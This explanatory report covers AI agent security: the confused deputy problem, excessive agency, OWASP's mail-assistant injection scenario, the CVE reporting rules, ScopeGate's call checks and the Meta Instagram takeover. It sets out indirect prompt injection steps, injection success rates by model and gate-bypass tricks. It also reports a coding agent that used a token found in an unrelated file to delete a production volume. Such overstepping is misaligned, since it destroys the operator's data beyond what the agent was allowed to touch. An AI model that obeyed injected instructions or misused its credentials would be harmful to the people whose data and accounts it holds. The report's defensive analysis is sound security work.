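# Excess permission as the flaw in AI agents: the confused deputy and excessive agency

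## How agents get their permissions and what counts as a reportable flaw

An AI agent is a program in which a language model chooses actions and carries them out through tools. A tool is a function the agent can call, such as "send mail" or "run a query". Some vendors call tools extensions, plugins or skills. Each tool needs permission to do its work, such as opening a mailbox or changing a database. This permission normally comes from the person or company the agent acts for.

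An attacker who can influence what the model writes may be able to use the agent's permissions against their owner. People who study such attacks disagree about which flaw to report. Some say the flaw lies in the model, because it followed the wrong person's instructions. Others say the flaw is excess permission, meaning permission to do things the agent's task never required, because the attacker would have gained little without it. The answer determines who has to fix the flaw, and sometimes whether anyone does.

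### How a model's text becomes an action

A language model produces only text, so other code has to carry out its actions. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual arrangement. The program around the model, called the host, shows it a list of tools and the arguments each one takes. The model writes a structured call that names a tool and gives the values to use. The host executes the call and returns the result as more text, and the model either writes another call or finishes.

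A call gets its permission when the host executes it. The host, or the tool it runs, holds a credential, typically a token, which is a string of characters that a service such as a mail provider accepts as proof of permission. The host attaches the token to the request. The service checks the token and, if it is valid, does what the request asks.

Surapani and colleagues point out that a single action by an agent can involve up to four parties: whoever asked for the task, whatever chose the action, whatever holds the credential, and the service that receives the request. When someone presses "send" in a mail program, the same person wants the message sent and decides to send it. With an agent, a model makes that decision, and it may have just read a dozen documents by other people. A valid token therefore shows that the agent may use the service, but not that anyone with the right to request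 this particular action did so. Surapani and colleagues treat this as a return of the confused deputy, a problem that Norm Hardy described in 1988 with a story about a compiler.

Hosts commonly connect to tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard Anthropic introduced in 2024 to link AI applications with outside systems (Granados, 2026, *MCP 2026 changes the rules*). A program called an MCP server offers tools. The host fetches the list of tools with a `tools/list` message and runs a tool with a `tools/call` message. The standard has spread fast. One study that Surapani and colleagues cite counted 177,436 agent tools in public MCP repositories, all created between November 2024 and February 2026.

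The sample call in the Model Context Protocol's *Architecture overview* requests the weather in San Francisco. It contains the tool's name, two arguments (the city and the units) and metadata: the protocol version, the name of the client software and the features that client supports. It has no field for why the call was made. A mail server would receive the same call to forward a message whether the mailbox's owner wanted it forwarded or a stranger's email prompted the call. Adding a field for the reason would probably not help much, since the model would fill it in, and if the email had fooled the model, the reason it gave would be wrong too.

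### What a token permits, and who decides

Many services issue their tokens through OAuth, a standard that lets a person give one program access to an account at another service without handing over a password. Each token carries scopes, which are labels for kinds of access. In Gmail, one scope lets a program view messages and settings, and another lets it send mail. A third lets it read, compose and send mail, and the broadest also lets it delete messages permanently, bypassing the trash. Google advises developers to choose the narrowest scope their program needs.

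An agent on Gmail gets its permissions when a developer picks the scopes and a user approves them while installing the app. Both decisions come before any particular email arrives. The scopes are also fairly broad. A program with the "send" scope can write to anybody, because nothing in Google's list limits who may receive the mail.

The Model Context Protocol (MCP) uses this mechanism for servers that a host reaches over the web. Under its *Authorization* (2026) specification, the client must send its token with every request, and the server must verify that the token is valid and was issued specifically for that server. The server returns an error if the token is expired or invalid, and normally also if its scope is too narrow. If the scope is too narrow, a client working for a user should then request a new token that includes both the missing scopes and the ones it already had.

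Under the MCP specification, clients should request only the scopes they need. If a server doesn't specify which scopes a request needs, the client requests every scope the server lists as supported. The protocol's designers intend that list to be minimal, but whoever runs the server decides what goes on it. Authorization is also optional in MCP. For servers that run on the user's own machine, the specification directs implementers to take credentials from the environment, so the server uses whatever keys are already there, with all the rights attached to them.

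In 1975, Saltzer and Schroeder's *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* set out the principle of least privilege, under which every program and user should work with the smallest set of privileges the job requires. Their main reason was that this limits the damage from an accident or error. The paper opens with the example of an airline whose reservation clerks can book and cancel seats for passengers they can name, but cannot print the full passenger list. The airline withholds the list even from honest clerks so that a police request for it goes to the right level of management. Like the clerk, an agent that strangers can write to may receive requests that someone else should decide.

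A companion principle in the same paper, complete mediation, requires the system to check that every access to every object is authorized. Saltzer and Schroeder noted that this requires a foolproof way to identify the source of each request. A mail service can identify the token used for a request quite reliably. But when an agent makes the request, the instruction behind it may have come from a paragraph in somebody's email, which the service can't detect by checking the token.

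They also cautioned that the principles are not absolute rules. They described a violation as "a symptom of potential trouble" and a reason to review the design to make sure that the trouble is accounted for or unimportant. On that view, an excess permission is grounds for suspicion, but whoever reports it still has to show the harm.

### The mail assistant

Attackers usually cause the harm through prompt injection, which is text that makes a model follow instructions its developer or user did not intend. In direct prompt injection, the attacker types the text into the system. In indirect prompt injection, the attacker plants it in something the agent will read, such as a web page, a document or an email. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of large AI developers, says in its issue brief *Emerging Security Practices for AI Agents* that the attack works when a system does not clearly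 separate trusted instructions from untrusted data. Prompt injection is older than agents, but it mostly produces bad text when used against a chatbot without tools, whereas it can make an agent take actions.

A mailbox is an awkward case because the agent has permission to use it, and anyone who knows the address can put text in it.

OWASP, a non-profit that publishes widely used lists of software security risks, builds its standard example on this. The scenario already appeared in the earlier OWASP's *LLM08* entry, and the fuller version is in OWASP's *LLM06:2025 Excessive Agency*. A personal assistant has access to someone's mailbox in order to summarise incoming mail. The job requires reading. The ready-made tool that the developer picked can also send, and OWASP's advice on narrowing such tools mentions deleting as well, so take the tool to have all three powers. The attack then runs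 like this:

1. The owner connects the assistant to the mailbox, with a token that lets the tool read, send and delete.
2. An attacker sends an email that contains instructions addressed to the model.
3. The assistant loads the email in order to summarise it, and the model follows the instructions as if the owner had written them.
4. The model searches the inbox for sensitive messages and writes a call that forwards them to the attacker's address.
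5. The host executes the call without asking the owner or checking the recipient.
6. The mail service finds a valid token that permits sending, and sends the messages.

At the last step, the mail service did exactly what its rules allow, which is part of why the case is hard to report.

OWASP gives three ways to avoid the outcome without changing the model: using a read-only tool, using a read-only token, or requiring the owner to press "send" on every message the assistant drafts. It files the example under excessive agency, a category for harm made possible by too much functionality, permission or autonomy, regardless of why the model went wrong. The category would also cover a model that forwarded the messages by mistake, without an attacker.

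The Frontier Model Forum uses nearly the same attack but breaks it down differently. The theft requires an agent that can read untrusted content, access private data and communicate externally, and removing any one of these abilities stops this attack. The summariser needs the first two because its job is to read private mail from strangers, but it does not need to send anything. Much of the appeal of blaming the permission is that the owner could remove the power to send without losing anything useful.

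### What a vulnerability report has to establish

If a researcher finds this assistant on sale and wants to report it, three systems affect how the report is handled. CVE (Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures) gives each publicly disclosed vulnerability an identifier and a record, so that everyone can refer to the same one. CWE (Common Weakness Enumeration) catalogues weaknesses, which are types of mistake. A vulnerability is an exploitable instance of a weakness in a particular product. CVSS (Common Vulnerability Scoring System) rates a vulnerability's severity from 0 to 10.

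The CVE Program's *CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) Operational Rules* (2026) give the most explicit test of what counts as a reportable flaw. They bind the organisations that assign CVE identifiers, many of which are software vendors covering their own products. A company's own bug programme can apply a different standard, but under either one a researcher will generally need to identify a product, an owner who can fix it, a broken security rule and an effect.

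A CVE record must identify at least one affected product, but for the mail assistant it isn't obvious which one to name. It could be the model, the assistant, the mail tool or the mail service, and these may come from four different companies. An agent that a firm builds for its own use can have the same flaw but usually won't get a record, because the rules discourage identifiers for products that were never publicly available.

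The CVE Program lets the numbering authority with the most appropriate scope, often the vendor, decide first whether a flaw gets an identifier. The vendor may not base that decision solely on the fact that the product involves AI. If a vulnerability is already public and the authority declines to assign an identifier or does not respond within 72 hours, a supervising body must decide. A flaw can get an identifier even if no fix exists. Still, a report tends to make little progress if it goes to a company that cannot change the faulty part, and with an agent it is often unclear which company can change it.

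Most of the argument is about whether a rule was broken. The CVE definition of a vulnerability includes conditions that allow someone to violate "an explicit or implicit security policy". In the mail assistant, the most explicit policy is the scope of the token, and nobody violated it, because the token allowed the assistant to send mail. The researcher has to appeal to an implicit policy, such as the expectation that a summariser will only summarise and that private mail will stay private. Most users would surely agree with that, but a vendor can answer that the user approved the permission on a screen that plainly listed it.

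The rules come closest to covering excess permission where they deal with default settings. Numbering authorities should treat insecure defaults as vulnerabilities, particularly when the resulting behaviour is surprising or poorly documented. They may decline when a default is consistently well documented and widely known. They should not count a well-documented change that an authorised user made to the default. So it matters a great deal who widened the permission. A researcher can argue that there is a vulnerability if the assistant ships with sending switched on and little documentation of it, but has much less to report if the owner switched it on after reading a clear warning. The test in the CVE Program's older, superseded *CVE Counting Rules* was whether there was evidence of a mistake or "design oversight" that violates the system's security policy. A summariser that can send mail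 looks a lot like a design oversight, but whether it violates the security policy is open to the same dispute.

The effect is easy to show once an attack has sent private messages to a stranger. It is harder to show for a permission nobody has abused, and under the current rules, conditions that lead to no security impact should not count as vulnerabilities. The assistant's power to delete mail is as unnecessary as its power to send it, but a report that only notes this power shows no effect. To show one, the researcher has to trigger a deletion, and the obvious way for an outsider to do that is a prompt injection. As a result, researchers often report the excess permission and the prompt injection together, and the recipient can read the report as a complaint about the model.

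### Where the flaw could lie

The model obeys the email, has an unneeded power to send, and faces no check before sending. Removing any one of these conditions stops this theft, so asking what caused it doesn't settle whether the flaw is one of them or the combination.

An attacker takes over an agent by getting the model to obey, and nobody can yet promise a model that is never fooled. The Frontier Model Forum describes failures in the model as probabilistic and hard to predict, while limits on tools and data can be deterministic. For example, an agent whose token doesn't permit sending email can't send any, however persuasive the message it reads. When OWASP (2026) announced the latest edition of its list of risks for language-model applications, the list's founder, Steve Wilson, argued that security should assume AI will sometimes fail or be fooled, and should put enforceable controls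 around what it can access and do.

Treating excess permission as the flaw also has a weakness, because whether a permission is unneeded depends on the task. If the owner wants an assistant that answers mail as well as summarising it, the assistant needs permission to send. That permission is no longer excessive, but the malicious email works just as well as before.

The missing check would cover both versions of the assistant, but leaving it out does not clearly break a rule. The Model Context Protocol (MCP) specification describes tools as "model-controlled", meaning the model can find and call them by itself. It recommends that a human always be able to deny a call but does not require any particular way for users to interact with tools, so a host that never asks the owner has ignored only a recommendation.

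The remaining option is to report the combination, which may well be the most accurate description but is awkward to file. The CVE Program directs numbering authorities to treat interdependent conditions as one vulnerability, and to consider whether each problem could be fixed independently when deciding if there are several. The mail assistant's flaw could count as one vulnerability, because the theft happened only because the assistant obeyed the attacker, had more permissions than it needed, and lacked a check. It could also count as several, because three different companies could each have prevented the theft alone.

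## The confused deputy, from a 1970s compiler to AI agents

A confused deputy is a program that uses its own authority for someone who lacks that authority, because it cannot tell whom it is acting for. *The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988) introduced the idea with a "nearly true story" from about eleven years earlier at Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. People who write about AI agents often cite the story, though not always for the same problem.

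### The compiler and the billing file

Tymshare's customers ran programs on shared machines, and the operating system controlled which files each program could write. One program was a compiler, which translates source code into a form the machine can run. It was in a directory called SYSX, and customers started it by typing `RUN (SYSX)FORT`. They could also name a file for the compiler to write debugging output to.

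Tymshare's engineers also had the compiler collect statistics on which language features people used and write them to a file called (SYSX)STAT. To allow this, they gave the compiler a "home files license", which let it write to any file in its own directory. The same directory contained (SYSX)BILL, which held the company's billing information.

A customer who had learned the name (SYSX)BILL gave it to the compiler as the destination for debugging output. The compiler tried to open that file for writing. Because the compiler had a licence for SYSX, the operating system opened the file, and the compiler overwrote the billing information. Hardy doesn't say whether the customer meant any harm.

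The access checks worked. The operating system confirmed that the compiler had permission to write to SYSX, but it never checked whether the customer did.

Hardy considers several repairs to the compiler and rejects them all. The compiler could refuse to write outside the customer's own directory, but customers had good reasons to send output elsewhere. It could refuse to write in SYSX, but the name SYSX didn't exist when the programmers wrote that code, and some people had a right to put files there. It could refuse the name (SYSX)BILL, but the directory held other sensitive files, and somebody would have to update the compiler whenever Tymshare added another.

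The code that wrote the debugging output was correct when it was written. In Hardy's account, it became wrong when Tymshare added the licence, and to notice this, someone would have had to examine every situation in which the compiler wrote a file. The same thing can easily happen to an agent. A developer tests a tool with a read-only token, a colleague later swaps in a broader token for another feature, and nobody rechecks the tool's code because it hasn't changed.

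### Ambient authority and capabilities

The compiler got its authority from the customer who ran it and from the licence, which gave it rights over SYSX. It should have used the licence to write the statistics and the customer's rights to write the debugging output. But it could not indicate to the operating system which authority each request relied on, so the operating system allowed a request if either was sufficient.

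Security researchers call this arrangement ambient authority, meaning permission that applies to whatever a program does, without the program specifying which permission it is using or for whom. The mail assistant's token is also ambient authority, because the host attaches it to every call.

Tymshare's first fix was a system call that let the compiler choose one of its two authorities before opening a file. If it chose the customer's, a request to write to (SYSX)BILL would fail, as it should. This worked for the compiler, but Hardy reports that some applications soon needed more than two authorities, that programs needed authority over more than files, and that the changes spread to other parts of the system.

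Hardy's preferred fix was the capability, an unforgeable reference that both names a resource and grants the right to use it. The compiler would hold a capability for the statistics file, and a customer who wanted debugging output would give the compiler a capability for the output file. The compiler would then write statistics using its own capability and debugging output using the customer's.

A customer who has no right to write to the billing file has no capability for it, and so can't pass one to the compiler. Typing the file's name doesn't help, because the compiler no longer opens files by name. The operating system doesn't have to work out whose rights apply, because the capability both identifies the file and grants the right to write to it. Unix programs can do something similar today when one program opens a file and passes the open file to another, which can write to it without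 being given its name.

Hardy was a senior architect at Key Logic, the company behind the capability-based operating system KeyKOS, so he had a commercial interest in this conclusion. He claims that such systems were smaller than conventional ones and performed excellently, but gives no measurements. He also warns that systems which added capabilities on top of traditional mechanisms sometimes got more of the disadvantages of both than the advantages. That warning matters for agents because nearly all of them work through mail services, databases and payment systems that their developers did not build and cannot redesign.

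### Why a confused deputy can have the right permissions

The compiler did have excess permission, since it needed to write only one file in SYSX but could write all of them. If Tymshare had followed the principle of least privilege by limiting the licence to (SYSX)STAT, the billing information would have survived.

But a customer could then have named (SYSX)STAT as the destination for debugging output, and the compiler would have overwritten the statistics. Hardy notes in a parenthesis that anyone trying to manage without capabilities must remember to protect the statistics file too. Tymshare could not narrow the licence further, because the compiler needs to write to the statistics file to record statistics. So a program with exactly the permissions it needs can still be a confused deputy.

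A program can also have excess permission without being a confused deputy. The mail assistant's power to delete messages is excess permission from the day the owner installs it, even if nobody ever sends it a malicious email. OWASP's category of excessive agency covers permissions like this one. A reviewer can find them by comparing what the program may do with what its task requires. To find a confused deputy, the reviewer has to compare the program's permissions with those of the person making the request, and then check whether the system makes that comparison before the program acts. The confused deputy has its own CWE entry, CWE-441.

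People conflate the confused deputy with excessive agency partly because narrowing permissions helps with both. If Tymshare's compiler had been licensed to write only to its statistics file, a careless or malicious customer could have destroyed some usage statistics but not the company's billing records. That would have been a big improvement, and probably enough for most companies.

A researcher who reports the wrong flaw will still have trouble, though. Suppose Tymshare has already cut the compiler's licence down to the statistics file. If the report says that the compiler has too much permission, Tymshare can correctly answer that the compiler needs what is left. The report would have to say that the compiler uses its own licence for a file that the customer chose.

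### The formal condition and the salary database

Siu, He and colleagues (2026), in *A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security*, give a formal condition for the confused deputy. They represent permissions as a graph in which users, agents, files and databases are all nodes. R is the set of permitted links, so (user, calendar) ∈ R means that the user may access the calendar. An agent that accesses a resource is a confused deputy when

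(user, resource) ∉ R and (agent, resource) ∈ R,

where "user" means the authenticated person who started the task. The user has no right to the resource, the agent has one, and the user's request leads the agent to use it.

Their example is an employee who asks a company's agent to show all employee salaries. The employee isn't allowed to open the HR database, but the agent is, because it also performs administrative tasks. If the agent runs the query, the employee sees everyone's salary without having access to the database. Tymshare's compiler meets the same condition, with the customer as the user and the billing file as the resource.

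The condition does not depend on whether the agent needs its access. Someone in HR might ask the same agent for the same figures every month, and taking away its access to the database would stop that work. For Siu and colleagues, the failure is that the agent used its own permissions when it should have used the employee's.

One could still call the salary case excess permission by measuring need separately for each request. The agent needs the HR database for its job as a whole, but not for anything this employee is entitled to ask. An agent that took on only the requester's rights at the start of each task would address both excess permission and the confused deputy. Often, though, a company gives one agent a single credential and lets all its staff talk to it. The agent can then have the right permissions for its overall job and still use them wrongly for a particular person.

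In their formal treatment, Siu and colleagues require every action to satisfy four properties, and they classify the salary case as a failure of "source authorization". By their definition, that property fails when an instruction comes from an unauthenticated source, but this employee had logged in. The case seems to fit better as a failure of data isolation, another of the four, which requires a permitted link between the place data comes from and the place it goes. Presumably there is no such link between the HR database and this employee. The distinction matters in practice because a company that checks only whether its users have logged in would let the salary request through.

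### When a stranger's text steers the agent

Siu and colleagues reserve "confused deputy" for cases in which an authenticated user gets something that only the agent is allowed to access. Mellafe Zuvic (2026), in *Capability Gates Are Not Authorization*, instead uses the term for cases in which attacker-controlled text induces a privileged program to misuse its authority. The attacker in that paper writes a web page, an email or a support ticket and may have no account on the system. The person the agent works for can be entitled to do everything the agent does.

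Under the formal definition, the mail assistant is not a confused deputy, because its owner may read the mailbox and send from it, which makes the condition (user, resource) ∉ R false. Siu and colleagues would call the attack indirect prompt injection, which requires that the agent followed an instruction from an unauthenticated source and that the resulting action does not serve the user's task. An email telling a summariser to send customer data to a stranger meets both requirements. A recipe website's instruction to bake at 350°F also comes from an unauthenticated source, but it is not an attack, because baking serves the task of a user who asked the agent to follow the recipe.

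Whether Hardy's account covers the mail assistant depends on which part of it one treats as the definition. The mechanism is much the same. One party picks the target, another party's authority permits the action, and the service that checks the authority cannot detect that the two parties are different. If the stranger counts as the requester, the requester lacks a right that the deputy has, and the request causes the deputy to use it.

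This broader reading has a precedent in web security. In cross-site request forgery, someone who is logged in to a bank visits a malicious page, which makes the browser send the bank a request to transfer money. The browser automatically attaches the login cookie, so the request looks like a valid order from the customer. Security writers commonly describe the browser as a confused deputy, even though the customer is entitled to move the money and the attacker never logged in.

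The wording of the 1988 paper fits the mail assistant less well. Hardy says the fundamental problem is that the compiler runs with authority from two sources, whereas the mail assistant has authority only from its owner. The paper also mentions a "companion problem", the Trojan horse, in which a program abuses the rights of the person who runs it. An assistant that forwards its owner's private mail does this, although nobody built it to. The mail assistant therefore falls somewhere between Hardy's two problems.

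The compiler was also right to accept a file name from its customer, because customers were supposed to choose where their output went. The mail assistant makes the additional mistake of treating the email as a request, which is prompt injection.

It seems reasonable to call both situations confused deputies, as long as the writer says which one is meant, because the two need different fixes. If the company's agent had run the salary query with the employee's rights, the database would have refused it. Running the mail assistant with its owner's rights would not stop the attack, because those are the rights the attacker wants to use.

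Some cases are hard to classify even with these definitions. Siu and colleagues describe a cooking assistant whose user asks it to order ingredients. The recipe page contains the words "use payment method ending in 9876", and the assistant pays with that card. The user wanted to buy ingredients, but the website chose which card to charge. Siu and colleagues call this a violation of source authorization. Yet their later combined formula allows an unauthenticated source whenever the action serves the task, so the payment would pass its source check. Hardy's description fits the case more easily, because the assistant used the user's authority to pay with a card the website named.

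### What changes when the deputy is a language model

The Tymshare compiler received the file name in a place reserved for file names. If the customer had instead written a comment in the source code asking for the output to go to (SYSX)BILL, nothing would have happened, because the compiler translated source code without acting on requests written in it.

A language model has no such separation. Siu and colleagues write an agent's choice of its next action as

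aₜ ~ f( · | p, Trₜ₋₁, Mₜ).

Here f is the model and aₜ is the action at step t. The user's prompt is p, Trₜ₋₁ is the record of everything the agent has done and read so far, and Mₜ is its memory from earlier sessions. Given all of this, the model assigns a probability to each possible action, and the agent samples one. The owner's request is in p and the stranger's email is in Trₜ₋₁, but both reach the model as text in one context. Developers can label the email as untrusted and train models to respect the label. This makes the model less likely to follow instructions in the email, but doesn't rule it out.

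This makes capabilities less effective for agents. They solve the compiler's problem because a programmer decides once, in code, that statistics go through one capability and debugging output through another. When an agent holds several of its owner's capabilities, the model chooses between them each time, and its input may include an attacker's text. The attacker can't supply a capability for the owner's inbox, but doesn't need to if the agent already has one and the text can get the model to use it. To restore the protection, a developer has to make the choice outside the model, for example by providing a reply tool with no recipient field.

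Tracing an action back to whoever asked for it is harder too. Siu and colleagues define a function that identifies which inputs acted as instructions for a given action, but they acknowledge that it is an ideal. The information has to be inferred from the workings of a neural network, and real systems approximate it with heuristics or other models. Tymshare's hat-switching call depended on the compiler's programmers knowing whose work each line of code was doing, and nobody knows that for certain about a line that a language model wrote.

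The other change is that a language model's mistakes are probabilistic. The compiler would have overwritten the billing file every time someone named it, so one test would have exposed the fault and another could have confirmed the repair. Mellafe Zuvic reports how often 27 models attempted an unauthorised tool call after reading a malicious instruction that presented the call as a necessary part of the user's task. The 12 cheaper models, of the kind a company might choose for high volumes of traffic, did so in 60.3% of trials on average, compared with 18.9% for the 15 flagship models. Rates for individual models ranged from 0% for Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview to 100% for GPT-4o mini.

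Wording mattered about as much as the choice of model. In separate paired tests, Mellafe Zuvic compared a crude injection with one that requested the same dangerous action as part of the task. GLM-4.7 went from 28.3% to 100%, Mistral Large from 2.7% to 45.9%, and Gemma 3 12B from zero to 57.1%, so testing Gemma with only the crude version would have missed the problem.

Latam-GPT, a model developed for Latin America, attempted the unauthorised call in only 4% of trials when the task-related wording was in Spanish, but in one Spanish payment scenario it did so in all ten trials. These figures come from one author's set of attacks, all delivered in the same way and within a single turn, and they count attempts in a sandbox, not successful thefts. Even so, they show that a low average in testing is little guarantee that a model will resist an attack in the next email it reads.

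### What agent frameworks check before a tool runs

If the model can't reliably keep requesters apart, the code that executes its calls might do so instead. Mellafe Zuvic examined three public codebases to see whether it does: LangChain (with its companion LangGraph) and LlamaIndex, which are libraries for building agents, and the Stripe Agent Toolkit, which connects agents to the payments company Stripe. In the paper's title, "capability" means a tool that the agent can call, a much looser sense than Hardy's.

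The audit looked in fixed versions of three codebases for a default check that runs after the model writes a call, decides whether the call's particular values are allowed, and refuses the call if it can't decide. All three codebases let the developer choose which tools the agent had, but none had such a check.

LangChain looks up the tool by name and runs it with the input the model supplied. LlamaIndex checks that the tool exists and passes on the model's arguments. Stripe's toolkit limits which actions an agent may take and relies on API keys with restricted scopes, but within those limits it forwards whatever amount, customer or redirect address the model wrote. Some of this code also checks the form of the arguments, which would stop a missing or malformed account number but not a well-formed one that belongs to an attacker, such as `acct_ATTACKER_999`.

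Mellafe Zuvic demonstrated the gap by giving LangChain a fixed malicious call in a simulated shop. The call changed the shop's payout account to the attacker's, and LangChain executed it through its normal path. No model took part, so the demonstration shows only what happens after a model has been fooled.

The paper's remedy, ScopeGate, is ordinary code that sits between the model and the tools. It puts each proposed call through these checks in order:

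1. The operator's policy must list the tool.
2. Restricted arguments, such as account numbers, must have values that the operator has approved.
3. Any sum of money must be a real number between zero and a ceiling.
4. A tool that could do damage if it ran twice must have a trusted key that prevents repetition.
5. ScopeGate refuses any call that has not passed every check, including one that causes an error along the way.

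The policy must come from the operator and never from anything a model wrote, because an injection that corrupts a call could also corrupt the rule for judging it. In the simulated shop, the policy approved only the merchant's own payout account, so ScopeGate refused the malicious call at the second check.

ScopeGate also blocked all 48 calls in a set of hand-written attempts to bypass it with tricks such as look-alike letters and invisible characters. These tests had earlier exposed a flaw in a prototype, which allowed a payment whose amount was the special value "not a number". A computer never counts that value as greater than the ceiling, so a simple comparison did not block the payment. In another experiment, the model GLM-5.2 played the attacker for 40 rounds and was told after each refusal why it had failed. ScopeGate blocked all 29 of its unauthorised calls. Of the other 11 calls,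 nine were malformed and two were harmless.

Three models working as payment agents, Latam-GPT, GLM-4.5-Air and GPT-4o mini, each attempted an unauthorised payout in all ten trials, and ScopeGate denied every attempt. It also allowed all ten legitimate calls, but ten is a small sample for measuring false refusals, which would lead a business to switch such a gate off. Mellafe Zuvic doesn't present these results as proof that nobody can get past ScopeGate.

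ScopeGate never establishes who asked for a call. Mellafe Zuvic defines authorisation as a decision about a concrete call made for a particular party and session, but the published algorithm uses the session only to look for the key that prevents repetition. If a malicious email led an agent to refund an approved customer who was owed nothing, ScopeGate would allow the refund as long as the sum was below the ceiling and the key was present. The equivalent at Tymshare would have been a list of files approved for debugging output. It would have protected the billing information, but it would also have blocked an administrator entitled to write in SYSX, unless someone had added the file in advance.

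So a control built to prevent the confused deputy problem works mostly by narrowing permission, down to the values a call may contain. That is probably the most a developer can do when nobody can be certain which text caused the call. It suits payouts, where the legitimate accounts are few and known beforehand, but it would work poorly for a mail assistant that writes to new people every day.

Mellafe Zuvic describes the gap in the three codebases as a documented design that makes the developer who builds the agent responsible for the missing check, and does not claim that the gap deserves a CVE identifier. That developer may well have assumed that the framework was doing the check.

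### The Instagram password resets

In spring 2026 attackers used Meta's AI support assistant to take over other people's Instagram accounts. Meta had introduced the assistant earlier in the year to help with account recovery and other support requests, according to Malwarebytes' *Meta’s AI support bot happily handed Instagram accounts to hackers* (2026).

Krebs on Security (2026) described the method shown in a video that hackers released on Telegram. The attacker used a VPN to appear to be near the account owner's home town, requested a password reset and chose to chat with the assistant. The attacker then told the assistant to link the account to a new email address. The assistant sent a one-time code to that address, and the code let the attacker reset the password.

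The hacker didn't need clever wording. In one video, the hacker wrote "Just link my new email address", gave the target's username and the new address, and said thank you. Willison (2026), the developer who coined the term "prompt injection", thought this hardly qualified as prompt injection.

404 Media's *Hackers Simply Asked Meta AI to Give Them Access* reported that the hijacked accounts included those of the Obama White House, the cosmetics chain Sephora and the Chief Master Sergeant of the US Space Force. Meta reported 20,225 people affected in its entry in the Office of the Maine Attorney General's *Data Breach Notices* (2026). It dated the breach to 17 April and its discovery to 31 May, so the method worked for about six weeks before Meta noticed.

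Meta blamed ordinary software. In a letter to the people affected, quoted in *Meta confirms thousands of Instagram accounts were hacked* (Whittaker, 2026), the company wrote that the tool "functioned as intended". According to the letter, a bug in a separate code path kept the system from checking whether the email address in the request matched the one on the account, so it sent password reset links to addresses it should have rejected.

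Malwarebytes called the incident a confused deputy because the chatbot had permission to change accounts but no way to verify that it was dealing with the owner. The description broadly fits, since the attackers got Meta's system to use its authority to reset a stranger's password, which they had no right to do themselves. The incident is closer to the Tymshare case than to the mail assistant because the attackers made their request to the chatbot directly and didn't plant anything for it to read.

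The formal condition fits this case less well, because it assumes an authenticated user whose rights the system can look up. People who have lost access to an account can't log in, so a recovery service has to work out who they are before it can compare anyone's rights. Meta's system failed at this earlier step. "Missing authentication" would describe the flaw at least as well as "confused deputy", and companies have accepted reports of missing authentication for decades.

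Whether the assistant also had excess permission depends on what Meta wanted it to do. Its job clearly included resetting passwords, but not sending the reset link to an address that wasn't on file, if Meta's letter is right that the system should have refused. However, people do lose access to old mailboxes, and a security blog quoted by Krebs on Security lists relinking a lost email address among the assistant's tasks. If so, the assistant needed the power to use a new address but lacked proof that the person asking owned the account.

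Schneier (2026), in *Hacking Meta’s AI Chatbot*, blamed the model instead. He wrote that Meta had probably blocked this one tactic, but that there are many others and "they cannot be blocked as a class", so language-model chatbots are not trustworthy enough for this work. This is a good argument against letting a model judge whether someone owns an account, but a less convincing explanation of this breach. If Meta's account is accurate, the system failed to compare two email addresses, a check that ordinary code can do every time, however persuasive the person in the chat is. A web form without that check would have let attackers take the accounts just as easily. However, Meta has an obvious interest in blaming a bug rather than its AI product, and outsiders can't inspect the code.

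The results of the other safeguards support putting the decisive check outside the conversation, provided the check is a good one. The hackers said their method failed on accounts with multi-factor authentication, according to Krebs on Security, and even a code sent by text message would probably have stopped them. But attackers reportedly got past an automated video-selfie identity check by running the victim's public Instagram photos through an AI video generator, according to The Decoder's *Hackers hijacked high-profile Instagram accounts by simply asking Meta’s AI chatbot*.

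Meta temporarily disabled the chatbot and removed the code path that had let it reset accounts, Whittaker reports. In its letter, the company called the flaw "a vulnerability in an AI-assisted account recovery system", an acknowledgment that most people who report an over-permissioned agent don't get. A vendor can tell the owner of the mail assistant that they approved its power to send, but Meta couldn't make that argument because none of its users had agreed to let the assistant hand their account to someone else.

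## Excessive agency and how to measure excess permission

An AI agent has what OWASP calls excessive agency when it can do damage because it can do too much or because nobody checks what it does. To find excessive agency, a reviewer starts with the agent's job rather than the person making the request.

### OWASP's definition and its three causes

OWASP defines excessive agency as the vulnerability that enables damaging actions in response to unexpected, ambiguous or manipulated output from a language model, "regardless of what is causing the LLM to malfunction". The cause can be an attacker's email, a badly written prompt, a weak model or a hallucination. OWASP calls this a vulnerability, but in CWE's terms it is closer to a weakness, because it names a type of mistake that a researcher still has to find in a particular product.

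OWASP gives three root causes. The first, excessive functionality, means the agent's tools can do things its task doesn't require. In OWASP's example, a developer wants an agent to read documents from a repository and picks a ready-made tool that can also modify and delete them. A tool the developer tried and abandoned also counts if the model can still call it.

Excessive permissions belong to the account or token the tool uses. OWASP describes a tool that is meant to read a database but connects with an identity that has UPDATE, INSERT and DELETE permissions as well as SELECT, the one needed for reading. Excessive autonomy means the agent takes high-impact actions without an independent check, such as deleting a user's documents without asking for confirmation.

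The mail assistant has all three, and each repair OWASP suggests removes one of them. A read-only tool removes the excess functionality, a read-only token removes the excess permission, and having the owner review each message removes the excess autonomy. OWASP also recommends logging and rate limits, but only to reduce the damage. A limit of ten messages an hour would stop a spammer but wouldn't help much against an attacker who wanted one particular contract.

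One of OWASP's examples of excessive permissions looks a lot like a confused deputy, so the category already covers part of that older idea under a different name. In the example, a tool that should read the current user's documents connects through a privileged account that can access everyone's. If one user persuades the agent to open another user's file, the agent has used authority that the user lacks, which is the formal condition that Siu and colleagues give. OWASP's remedy is to carry out each action in the context of the user who asked for it, with the minimum privileges necessary.

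Excessive agency may be too broad a category. If an agent does harm with a power it didn't need, the cause is excessive functionality or permissions. If it did need the power, a reviewer can usually say that a person should have approved the action, and call the cause excessive autonomy. Very few harmful actions by an agent fall outside these three causes. That breadth is fine for a checklist, but a vendor who receives a report headed "excessive agency" learns little until the researcher names the power and explains why the task didn't need it.

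Android Developers' *Mitigate excessive agency vulnerabilities*, Google's guidance for app developers, emphasizes the power itself more than OWASP's definition does. It describes the flaw as a model receiving unnecessary or overly permissive abilities to interact with other systems. By that definition, the mail assistant's delete function is a flaw before anything goes wrong. OWASP's definition refers to the damaging actions that the condition makes possible, which raises the question of what those actions are and how likely they are.

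### The PocketOS deletion

The category applies whatever the reason for the model's error, so it includes accidents. *Excessive Agency in LLMs*, a guide by the monitoring software vendor Coralogix, mentions one at the software company PocketOS. A coding agent ran into a credential mismatch, found an API token in an unrelated file, and deleted a production volume (storage holding the live service's data) at the hosting company Railway.

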